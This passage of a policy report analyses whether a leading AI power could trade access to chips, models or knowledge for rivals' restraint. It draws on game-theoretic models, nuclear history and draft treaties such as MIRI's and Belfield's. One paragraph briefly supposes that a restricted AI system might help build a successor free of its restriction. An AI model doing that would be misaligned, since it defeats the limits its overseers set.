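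In practice the terms affect one another. A supplier that punishes one customer with a cutoff raises c, but other customers may conclude that their own supply is less certain and a domestic capability worth more. India's insistence on lifetime fuel stocks after the Tarapur dispute fits this pattern. If a government values independence for its own sake, as Iran's says it does, that value belongs in D, and more reliable delivery does not reduce it.

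The leader also has to want the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a treaty between two AI powers. A state would stay out if it expected to win the race, valued winning highly and saw little risk of catastrophe. But under plausible assumptions, even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might gain from joining, and the state that is behind could offer it concessions.

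### How restraint can weaken the promise

The political scientist William Spaniel (2019) studies when one state can use concessions to keep a rival from building nuclear weapons in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*. He finds that no concessions are necessary if the rival faces a credible threat of preventive war, or if a bomb would cost too much. Otherwise, the first state offers concessions that match the value of the weapons programme, and the rival accepts them. The deal lasts because the rival would start building if the concessions stopped.

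*Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements*, from Duck of Minerva, points out that a state trying to keep a rival from building a bomb has to make concessions in every period. But these can be smaller than what the rival could demand with a bomb, because building one is expensive.

The deal breaks down when the state expects to lose its ability to build. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel, 2016) describes this as a commitment problem, in which the rival would like to promise concessions indefinitely but will stop making them once the state can no longer respond by building. Spaniel (2019) applies this reasoning to the Soviet bomb. The United States was too exhausted after the Second World War to threaten a preventive war credibly, but might be able to do so later. Moscow therefore had a limited time in which to build, and could expect no concessions if it waited.

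With AI, a state could lose its ability to race by keeping its side of the bargain. If it stops frontier research while the leader continues, the gap grows and the value of going alone falls. In the earlier example, suppose D starts at 100 and falls by 10 each year, while the other numbers stay the same. The promise has to be worth 50 in the first year, 40 in the second and nothing by the sixth. After that, the leader could withdraw access and the laggard would still gain nothing by racing. A laggard that foresees this has reason to doubt the promise from the start.

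Governments understand that a capability can be worth keeping because others will offer concessions to limit it. The Carnegie Endowment cites a former spokesman for Iran's nuclear negotiators, who said that after the exposure of Iran's secret work in 2003, the negotiators sought the largest concessions they could get in return for cooperation.

### A model of sharing in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose that the leader get around the commitment problem by sharing knowledge. Their paper, on the site of the research group GovAI, is a working draft marked preliminary. They reached several of its results by numerical computation rather than general proof.

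The model has two states. The leader starts with more units of AI knowledge than the laggard, and the difference is the gap. Play proceeds in periods, each with the same steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research has some chance of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge. It also has some chance of causing an accident that harms both states.
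3. A discovery by the more advanced state may turn out to be the breakthrough, "transformative AI". Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries this will take.
4. If the breakthrough has not arrived, the leader decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

Ordinary knowledge pays off in every period. The states split the benefit of what they both know, while the leader keeps the whole benefit of what only it knows. The first state to reach the breakthrough receives a prize, and the other suffers a loss, in every later period.

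Without an agreement, the states usually race. Under the sharing agreement, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit, so the gap stays constant. If the leader withholds a unit or the laggard does any research, both return to racing permanently, which game theorists call a grim trigger. The leader keeps the breakthrough when it comes.

The leader is guaranteed to win. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents. But the laggard also gives up any chance of winning and accepts the loss that comes with being second, so it agrees only if it would probably have lost the race anyway.

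In the main example, the discount factor is 0.95, so a benefit one period away counts for 95 percent of the same benefit now. Each period of research has a 0.4 chance of a discovery, and each frontier discovery has a 0.1 chance of being the breakthrough, so under the agreement the breakthrough would take 25 periods on average. The prize is 1 per period and the loss is 4.

In this example, ordinary AI knowledge is valuable enough that the laggard would race even with no hope of winning, so the leader cannot just wait for it to give up. Each unit of knowledge the laggard learns on its own is worth 0.45 per period, or about 8.6 over all future periods. A period of research has a 0.4 chance of a discovery, so its expected benefit is about 3.4, compared with 1.25 for the research and the expected harm from accidents.

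The table shows what each state would do at different gaps, and what changes when the loss from coming second is smaller.

| Gap | Leader, loss of 4 | Laggard, loss of 4 | Leader, loss of 1 | Laggard, loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| 3 or more | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |

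With a loss of 4, the agreement works only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1, the laggard's chance of overtaking the leader is too good to give up. At 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. With other numbers, the agreement can work at more than one gap.

In the model, access is necessary for restraint only under some conditions. If ordinary AI knowledge is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops research whether or not the leader shares anything. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader may keep sharing however far ahead it is, because it wants to prevent the laggard's accidents. And if ordinary knowledge is worth too much, both states race however large the gap between them. The paper nonetheless treats the NPT as evidence that trading access for restraint can be necessary.

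### How lower stakes can remove the deal

Two rivals can find it harder to agree when less depends on winning. In the example, cutting the loss from 4 to 1 makes the laggard willing to give up the breakthrough at any gap, but the leader then refuses to share at any gap, so there is no deal. The leader had been sharing partly because it feared coming second, and with less to fear it prefers to keep its discoveries.

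*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a different result. In its model, two states each choose to pause work on superintelligence or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful losing control of the technology has to be for a mutual pause to be stable.

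The two models give different results because they assume different agreements. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states stop and neither has to give the other anything. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader continues and gives up part of its advantage. A less decisive race would therefore help an agreement in which both states stop, but could weaken one that relies on the leader to provide access.

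### Why sharing can last when payments do not

Stafford and Trager also consider a leader that pays the laggard not to do research but shares no technology. A single large payment fails without an outside enforcer, because the laggard can take the money and resume research. Regular payments avoid that problem but let the technology gap grow with every discovery the leader makes.

As the gap between leader and laggard grows, a race becomes less dangerous to the leader, so the leader is willing to give the laggard less to prevent one. If the laggard would eventually drop out of a race anyway, the leader can at some point end its concessions without consequence, so the laggard would start racing before then. The leader expects this and ends them earlier, which gives the laggard reason to race earlier still. The same reasoning repeats back to the start, so they never make the deal.

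Sharing knowledge avoids this because it keeps the gap constant. The laggard's threat to race is as credible in the fiftieth period as in the first, so the leader still has a reason to deliver. Sharing has the clearest advantage over payment when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off.

Payments do work in some cases, including some where sharing fails. When discoveries are slow, a laggard may expect many years of payments before the leader can safely stop. A growing gap also makes it less likely that an unexpected event will tempt the laggard back into the race. But as in Spaniel's nuclear bargains, a leader that promises money or knowledge has reason to keep its promise only while the laggard can still respond to a breach.

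### When one side cannot see what the other is doing

In the basic model each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in two extensions.

In one model, the laggard can do research in secret while continuing to receive the leader's technology. It cannot use its own discoveries extensively without revealing them, and an accident would also expose the secret research. For some parameter values, the laggard would still gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. For others, the agreement holds even though the leader cannot check compliance at all. This can happen when the breakthrough is a long way off or when accidents are likely or damaging, because the laggard then does better to accept free technology than to pay for secret research that it will probably never benefit from.

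In the other extension, the laggard cannot see when the leader makes a discovery, so the leader shares one unit on a fixed schedule. This can work when discoveries are neither too frequent nor too rare, their benefits are moderate and few of them are likely to be the breakthrough. But the gap now changes by chance. If the leader has an unlucky run, the laggard may catch up, and the leader will have nothing to deliver on the next scheduled date. The deal then collapses even though neither side cheated, because the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

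These results show that perfect inspection is not always necessary. However, each extension hides only one state's actions. In a real agreement, the leader might doubt that the laggard had stopped, while the laggard might doubt that the leader was sharing its best work. The draft does not establish that an agreement could hold if both states had these doubts.

### Hosted access may work more like payment

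In a footnote to their discussion of payments, Stafford and Trager mention hosted access as another way for a leader to compensate a laggard, but they do not model it.

Their reasoning nevertheless suggests that hosted access would work more like payment than like shared knowledge, though this is not one of their results. The laggard benefits while the service runs, but if the leader ends it, the laggard has neither the model nor the knowledge to build one. If the laggard has also stopped its own research, it is further behind than when it joined. In that case, the leader has less reason each year to continue the service, and the laggard can foresee this.

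The comparison isn't exact. A company that sells hosted access earns money from it, so it may have a commercial reason to continue, whereas the leader in the model loses part of its advantage whenever it shares. Engineers who use a hosted AI system also keep what they learn if the service ends. Whether a rival with hosted access could still threaten to race would depend on how much its engineers learn and how much that would help them build a frontier model.

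A laggard could also insist on keeping a research programme below the agreed limit. Stafford and Trager allow for this, since states without nuclear weapons may still study civilian nuclear technology. The programme would make the leader's promise more believable, but it would also shorten the time the laggard needed to break its own promise. Transferring the model itself to a licensed organisation in each participating country, an option in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would have the same two effects.

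### What the leader will do after it wins

A laggard that lets the leader reach the breakthrough first also has to consider how the leader will use it. In Stafford and Trager's model, the game ends at the breakthrough and the laggard suffers a fixed loss. A real government might fear for its survival, and then no amount of access would be enough unless it also believed the leader would use the breakthrough with restraint.

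Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the existence of other countries, to reduce the risk that a frightened rival attacks first. They do not propose trading access for limits, but such a trade needs the same kind of trust.

Even a sincere promise of access may be a poor guide to the leader's later behaviour, for two reasons. The balance of power may shift so far that the consequences restraining the leader today no longer matter to it. Its intentions may also change, because new people take office or because overwhelming power changes what the same people want.

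Governments often make a promise more credible by accepting a penalty for breaking it. For example, a leader that makes a public commitment loses reputation if it breaks its word. In the formal model by Patell and Guest, such a penalty stops an aggressive leader only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. That condition is hard to meet, because voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might have lost the means to do so.

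A leader could also pay costs, either immediately or in instalments, that do not depend on how it later behaves. Patell and Guest think these would reassure rivals very little. An aggressive leader has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would willingly pay the same amount and wait.

Patell and Guest see more promise in having the leader put up something valuable that it can recover by behaving well. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party, which could keep or destroy them if Washington broke its commitment. For example, it could house large numbers of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, while American users work with them remotely. The host could seize the chips after a breach. The same idea might support an access guarantee if the supplier risked losing the chips when it cut off a compliant customer. But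 Patell and Guest warn that assets that seem valuable today could become trivial to a country with powerful AI, and that an aggressive leader might take them back by force.

A stronger approach, called a foreclosure guarantee, would make the harmful action impossible or extremely difficult. Developers might build AI systems that lack the relevant capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when the developers' own government asks. But nobody can yet make AI systems refuse such requests reliably. A rival would also have to verify the systems it knew about and be satisfied that there were no secret ones. Even a restricted system might invent a weapon that works without it, or help build a successor that lacks the restriction.

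Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain overwhelming power. They are more hopeful if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible or expect it to be temporary, because partial assurance may then be enough to prevent an attack. This is reasonable for avoiding war, but a state would probably want more assurance to give up its own frontier research than to refrain from starting a war.

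A believable promise of restraint by the leader could also make access deals easier. Suppose the promise cut the laggard's potential loss from 4 to 1 in Stafford and Trager's example but left the leader's at 4. The laggard would then cooperate at every gap and the leader would still cooperate at gaps of 1 and 2, so the deal would work at both gaps instead of only at 2. Stafford and Trager do not consider unequal losses, but this result follows from the incentives they report. Reducing the stakes for both sides, by contrast, destroys the deal in their example.

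### How far the assumptions hold

Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by arguing that the computing infrastructure and talent needed for superintelligence are very concentrated. That describes the frontier fairly, but access agreements would also involve other countries. A second supplier makes a cutoff less damaging to the customer and gives the customer more bargaining power, as the option of turning to China or Russia did for Saudi Arabia. Several laggards would also differ in how far they trail the leader, so terms that satisfied a distant one might not satisfy one close to catching up. Sharing with either might help the other if knowledge leaked between them.

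The sharing agreement also depends on the laggard accepting that the leader will win. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject permanent second place. If they are right, the agreement suits middle powers better than it suits the leader's main rival. A mutual pause would not require this concession, but it has a different problem with time.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which two countries stop advancing their AI capabilities but keep acquiring computing power. At first, a follower that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.74 months because it has far more computing power, even though the capability gap is unchanged. Deterring a secret advance therefore requires more monitoring as time passes. Voluntary cooperation can last until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring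 costs half as much. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts.

Gan's result also suggests a weakness in Stafford and Trager's sharing model, which assumes that the threat stays the same as long as the gap does. If computing power keeps growing, the laggard may be able to close the same gap faster each year, and an agreement that began in the workable range could gradually move towards the range where the laggard prefers to race.

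The basic model also assumes that states would punish a breach by returning permanently to racing. Both would suffer, so after a single missed delivery they might prefer to renegotiate, and a punishment that both expect to abandon deters less. The race could also be more dangerous than the basic model implies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), also a draft marked preliminary, lets states choose how much safety to sacrifice for performance. In its model, a fairly capable laggard facing a bitter enemy cuts corners to gain a chance of winning. The leader would then have more reason to share with a hostile rival close behind it, but the hostility would also make the laggard less willing to trust the arrangement.

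Knowledge in the model also comes in countable units, but nobody can count AI knowledge this way. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could instead hand over all its research up to a certain date, or release particular advances on a schedule. Either would make delivery easier to check, but the states would still have to agree on the size of the gap between them. In the main example, if the true gap is 2 but the leader thinks it is 3 and the laggard thinks it is 1, both will defect from an agreement that would have benefited them.

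Better information might not solve this. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may drastically reduce safety to win when they learn they are close. In their model, public information makes races safer overall than private information does, except when even a small lead is likely to decide the outcome.

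A developer that uses models internally before releasing them can hide its progress from rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that may slow down because both would suffer from a disaster. Slowing down is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Stafford and Trager worry less about hidden progress by the leader, since the laggard has already conceded the breakthrough. But a laggard whose only protection is the threat to race again needs to know how far behind it is, and it may not be able to judge that from the leader's public models.

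## What do AI proposals offer countries that accept limits?

In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard knows that in return for restraint it will receive one older unit of knowledge for each discovery the leader makes. Draft terms for a real AI agreement are vaguer about what countries would receive, and tend to be more precise about what a country would lose by staying out. The proposals can be compared by what a country would receive, which countries would qualify, what they would have to accept, and what non-parties would lose.

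### Resources, access and money

Clare and colleagues sort benefit sharing by what is shared. A government or company can share the resources for making AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It can also share access to finished systems or the money that AI earns. A country that receives resources may be able to build its own models, while one that receives access can only use what others have built, and one that receives money is not committed to either.

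When a country accepts limits in exchange for AI benefits, it matters which benefits it would keep after a dispute with the provider. It would keep its trained engineers and its chips, although the chips would age. It could lose hosted access the same day. It would keep money it had already received, but the donor could easily withhold the next year's payment. Unfortunately, the benefits that are hardest to take back are often the ones that most help a country compete. Clare and colleagues warn that giving more developers the means to reach the frontier could push all of them to cut back on safety testing.

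People must also be able to afford access. In early 2025, moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 a month, which Clare and colleagues put at roughly 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, and many people could use free models. But about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access, so cheaper models alone would not have reached them. A promise of access that leaves out price and infrastructure has the same weakness as Article IV of the NPT, which preserved a right to reactors without specifying who would pay for them.

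Promises of money have a poor record. Rich countries have long had a UN target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 donors exceeded it. Under one AI proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and assigned the rest to a non-profit, but by early 2025 the company was reportedly planning to abandon this arrangement to attract investment. A country would be unwise to give up much for a share of future AI profits unless the promise were legally binding.

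People also support benefit sharing for different reasons. Clare and colleagues distinguish speeding up development in poorer countries, giving those countries control over their own technology, and advancing the geopolitical aims of leading states. Normally, only supporters with geopolitical aims ask for limits in return, and safety is just one of those aims. A leading state may also share AI to win allies or to help its companies gain customers before a rival's companies do.

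A supplier's mixed motives can weaken a condition of restraint. If Washington supplies a country mainly to keep Chinese firms out, it may hesitate to cut that country off for breaking a safety rule, because China could then take over the market. Nuclear suppliers faced the same temptation, and Fuhrmann found that strategic interests explained their cooperation agreements much better than concern about non-proliferation did.

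*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) treats limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities as part of benefit sharing, alongside redistribution of economic gains and technology transfer with training. It focuses mainly on the "Global Majority", the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere where most people live. On this view, a fair arrangement should protect everyone from the spread of these capabilities, including countries that had no part in creating the danger.

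This is more appealing than treating safety as a condition that poor countries must meet to get help. But its parts still conflict, because training people to build AI can also spread the skills that a non-proliferation policy tries to contain. The framework is also designed for countries with little access to AI, so we can't learn much from it about what would persuade a close rival of the leader to stop.

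### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, the Pope and several AI companies and academics called for an "IAEA for AI". They gave little detail about how it would work, but researchers soon began to provide some.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) outlines several possible bodies, including a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced systems and distribute them to countries that might otherwise go without. Of the early ideas, this comes closest to a duty to provide access, because distribution would be the body's job. The obvious difficulty is that some of those systems could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

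Trager and colleagues concentrated on enforcement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries rather than individual companies. Members would refuse to import goods that uncertified countries had made using AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Certification would mostly let a country keep trading as before. Even a country without an AI industry would have a reason to join, since its exporters may use AI in ordinary work. But a government might reasonably describe the benefit as protection from a penalty that the members had invented.

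O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) combines the two approaches. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with one another and stop non-members from undercutting them, largely by controlling chips. The name recalls Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, but O'Keefe would attach limits to the benefits from the start.

None of these designs became an agreement between governments, though governments did take up testing. In 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced models. The institutes can share evidence about risks, which may eventually help governments agree on limits, but the network does not guarantee chips or models to countries outside it. Later proposals have drawn on the earlier designs. Clare and colleagues cite O'Keefe's plan as an example of a "Grand Bargain" for AI, and the certification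 of national rules reappears in a plan for controlling chips.

### Certified regulation as the price of chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, sets out that plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments would first regulate frontier AI at home, with risk assessments before the largest training runs, security rules for model weights, audits of data centres and tests before release. An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and monitor compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the standards.

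A compliant country would be "permitted to accumulate large amounts of compute" by buying chips, but no supplier would have to sell to it. Belfield notes that the best chips are in short supply, so a country could pass every inspection and still wait behind richer customers. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote access through training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for public purposes.

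The plan relies on chip production being concentrated. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps, so a small group of governments could enforce the agreement. The agreement would also leave most computing unrestricted. Belfield and his earlier co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

Buyers would need a continuing supply of AI chips, because chips lose their value for frontier AI when a better generation arrives. Reactor fuel, by contrast, can be stored for years. This need gives suppliers lasting influence, but a cutoff would not be immediately disastrous because installed chips would keep working. A government that lost supply might have a year or two to settle the dispute or look for another supplier.

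One of the proposed technical controls could take that time away. Belfield discusses chips that need a regularly renewed digital certificate and slow down or stop without one. This is meant to disable smuggled chips. But if the supplier alone issued the certificates, a buyer who owned the chips would depend on the supplier almost as much as a user of hosted access does. Controls that needed the consent of several parties might reduce this problem.

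The offer also may not extend to the leader's main rival. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely than one that includes it. In principle, China could meet the standards later and regain access to chips. But Belfield writes only that participating states "can reassess" a country's position if it comes into compliance. They would remain free to keep the restrictions, so a distrusted rival would have little reason to slow down first.

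### Supervised access in MIRI's drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter arrangement. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The November 2025 version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A related version from If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

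Both drafts measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Parties would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs freely. The ban would cover a run the size of the one used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

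These limits apply to the United States and China as well. All parties could keep using existing AI and continue specialised work such as medical research and self-driving vehicles. Unlike a bargain in which the leader keeps advancing and shares some of its results, this one would give no party a share in later frontier models, because nobody could train them.

Article I of both drafts lets "only Parties" carry out AI work that would be unsafe without international supervision, or own the relevant chips. This restriction is meant to protect the parties and "all life on Earth". The NPT never went this far, and for years its members sold reactors to states outside it. Article VI of the drafts gives sales of AI chips between parties "a presumption of approval" and sales to non-parties "a presumption of denial".

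MIRI's agreement would set tighter rules for chipmaking machines than for chips. Even a sale between parties would require the consensus of an Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or later withdraw. MIRI's researchers worry that a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave. They are probably right to be stricter about the machines, since a chip is useful for a few years while a factory can keep producing new ones. Members could therefore buy chips much more easily than the machines to make them, and nuclear suppliers wanted a similar arrangement for fuel and enrichment technology.

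The drafts do not promise access to models. Under Article XIII, parties "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. A country with data centres would gain a good deal from joining because it could keep them running, but a country that has none and can't afford to build any would mainly gain permission to build them. The version from If Anyone Builds It lets members contribute towards training and beneficial uses of safe AI but doesn't require them to.

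Non-parties might also lose less than Article I suggests. MIRI's researchers explain that a non-party could still rent monitored chips located in a member country, unless the parties decided to forbid this too. They also mention barring non-parties from hosted models. If renting remained legal, a small country that never planned to own a large data centre would have little to gain from membership. Closing that route would strengthen the incentive to join, but would also take away services that the country already used, which looks much more like punishment. (For states that try to build prohibited AI outside the agreement, MIRI relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, force.)

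The table sets out the main terms of each proposal.

| Proposal | Offer | Who would receive it | Condition | What non-parties would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, Frontier AI Collaborative | Advanced AI systems from a joint body | Countries that might otherwise go without | Not worked out in detail | No specific penalty |
| Trager and colleagues | Continued trade in goods made with AI, and in chips | Certified countries | National oversight that meets international standards | Markets for those goods, and possibly chip imports |
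| O'Keefe | A share of AI's benefits | Members of an alliance | Domestic safety rules and non-proliferation | Advanced chips and high-risk frontier models |
| Belfield | Permission to buy advanced chips, plus help with skills and infrastructure | Countries that pass the agency's checks | Certified regulation and tracking of chips | Large quantities of advanced chips |
| MIRI's agreement | Permission to own, buy and use AI chips under supervision | All parties | Training limits, inspections and restrictions on research | Purchases of AI chips and chip-making machines, and possibly rented computing |

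### Is any of these offers a guarantee?

An access guarantee has to specify what happens if the supplier fails to deliver. The proposals focus far more on making sure the recipient complies.

Suppose a country with a national data centre has joined MIRI's agreement, and its scientists want to train a model of local weather and crops with 10²³ operations. By MIRI's estimate of chip performance, about 160 H100s could finish the training in a week. The government would first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computing required. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, at the site. The scientists could use only methods on an approved list.

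If one inspector refused, the government could complain and, after allowing five days for an explanation, take the matter to the Executive Council. But the council's only initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto, so the country that refused could block a decision in the complainant's favour. The council's technical body may exempt safe activities, such as medical technology, from the usual limits. A crop model might qualify, but either council member could veto the exemption.

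A country could lose the use of its existing chips without having broken any rule. Under Article VII, operators must switch off chips if the available verification methods can't show that nobody is misusing the chips. That is a sensible precaution in an agreement meant to prevent human extinction, but the owner bears the loss when inspection technology is inadequate. The article provides no compensation or substitute computing power.

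The version from If Anyone Builds It is more favorable to the applicant. An international agency would review the training run, which would be approved automatically if the agency did not answer within 30 days. The agency could extend the deadline any number of times, but the country could appeal against excessive delay to a council of 15 members, ten of them elected by the parties. This is the closest thing to a remedy in MIRI's access rules, but it addresses slow decisions and would not help a country whose supplier stopped selling chips.

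The two versions also differ on how easily the terms could change. Under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, any party can block an amendment to the main text by objecting. Under MIRI's agreement, the Executive Council can amend the text by itself, and other parties can only make recommendations. MIRI's researchers want the council to be small so that it can respond quickly as AI changes, and they point out that the limits are also harder to weaken because the United States and China must both agree. Any other country that joined would be accepting obligations that those two governments could later rewrite without its consent.

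The If Anyone Builds It treaty would make withdrawal difficult. It has no end date, and a party must give 12 months' notice to withdraw, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year, the party would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. This closes a gap in the NPT, whose members can acquire nuclear technology legally and then withdraw. But joining also puts equipment a country already owns at risk, so a government that doubted whether the other parties would keep their word might prefer to stay out.

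Belfield's agreement binds exporters only to withhold chips from countries that fail the checks. Clare and colleagues warn that recipients could end up more vulnerable than before if they plan around benefits that a leading state then withdraws. They think benefit sharing will probably need ways to hold suppliers to their commitments, but they leave it to future negotiations to work out which assurances governments and companies could offer.

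These offers are conditional permissions and promises. Even the IAEA's small fuel bank goes further, because it holds a stock of uranium and has rules for deciding when a state may draw on it. An AI agreement that included both the United States and China could do something comparable if each committed to supply any compliant country that the other had cut off, and a neutral panel judged compliance. Such a commitment would be hard for rivals to negotiate, but it would give other members a reason to want both countries in the agreement.

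### What poorer countries have asked for

Developing countries have mostly asked for help in using and building AI, and for a say in the rules. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI capacity-building that China had proposed and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. It called for cooperation on technology, training and finance. The UN's AI Advisory Body, a group of experts, recommended a global fund for AI that year, but in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments asked only for options for voluntary funding.

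The international AI summits have also taken up wider access to AI. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, France's national AI commission recommended a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries, as Belfield recounts. The summit launched a public-interest foundation with initial funding of about $400 million. India made wider distribution of AI resources a working theme of its February 2026 summit in New Delhi.

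These requests resemble Article IV's promise of help more than the whole peaceful-use bargain, because the governments making them do not usually offer to give up frontier AI in return. Few of them could develop it anyway, so a leader in AI that wanted only to stop rival frontier projects would have little strategic reason to help them.

Belfield uses the term "compute haven" for a country that uses weak rules to attract AI developers, much as a tax haven attracts money. A country with electricity, land and an investor willing to bring the chips could become one even without its own leading AI company. It might therefore be worth offering such a country benefits in return for agreeing to regulate data centres and stop smuggling. But this gives the most bargaining power to countries with cheap energy and access to capital, which are rarely the poorest. If leaders offered access only to countries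 that could plausibly cause trouble, other governments might conclude that they would gain by looking more dangerous.

The demand for a say has had even less success. A UN report that Clare and colleagues cite looked at seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. MIRI's two drafts differ on how much say they offer. The version from If Anyone Builds It gives every party one vote on the budget and general policy at an annual conference. In MIRI's agreement, the Executive Council sets policy, and review conferences take place every three years. This narrower arrangement may suit Washington and Beijing, but it would recreate the division between states that make the rules and states that must follow them, which many states resented in the NPT.

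### Does the bargain mainly serve the leaders?

Clare and colleagues describe two ways benefit sharing could become coercive. A leading state might restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for an agreement that preserved its lead. Or it might supply AI generously until another country's public services depended on it, then threaten to cut it off over an unrelated policy. They note that people who want technological self-determination would see such coercion as a failure, while a leading state might see it as the purpose of sharing.

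Conditions can also reduce the independence that a recipient hoped to gain. Chips that report on their own use help inspectors detect dangerous training, but a government may not want a foreign power to know what its data centres are doing. Not all of these conditions concern safety, and some agreements might even forbid the recipient to develop competing models or use another company's cloud services.

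One argument for conditional access is that dangerous AI could harm people anywhere. Clare and colleagues note that poorer countries might suffer most from its misuse because they have fewer resources to respond. Sharing powerful technology without any safeguards would therefore be a disservice to some of the people it is meant to help. Self-interest can also make an AI leader's promises more reliable. The record on foreign aid suggests that governments often neglect commitments that bring them little benefit, but a leader that needs other countries' cooperation has a reason to keep supplying them.

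The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and Belfield expects those controls to last. He argues that an agreement would at least give an excluded country a known way to regain access. This argument is fairly strong for China, which could gain something it now lacks, but weaker for a country that can already buy the chips and would face a new condition on doing so. Belfield accepts that large importers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent this.

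These replies justify making access depend on safety, but not letting the supplier change the conditions alone or use a cutoff to win an unrelated dispute. An agreement could list the permitted grounds for a cutoff and let a body independent of the supplier decide whether they apply. Leaders would lose some influence under such an agreement, which may be why the offers so far leave so much to their discretion. But as long as they keep that discretion, a country that can afford its own chips and models has good reason to hedge.

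## How have states reacted when access to AI chips and models was withdrawn or made conditional?

The United States has already used this discretion, first over AI chips and then, in June 2026, over models. These cases are the best available evidence of how governments behave when their supply of AI is uncertain. They show whether governments hedged, bargained for better terms, moved closer to the supplier or turned to another one. But no government that lost access had promised to limit its own AI or been offered supply in return for restraint, so the cases don't test whether such an offer would work or whether a government would break its promise after losing access.

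The timing of these reactions matters because governments often present existing plans as responses to the latest shock, much as Iran cites Eurodif to justify enrichment. The cutoff may have increased support for policies that officials were preparing before June 2026, but it did not cause those policies.

### Chip controls on China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, which designs most such chips, began selling slower versions to Chinese customers, and a year later the department restricted those as well. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. The department relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December President Trump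 said that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200 if the government received 25 percent.

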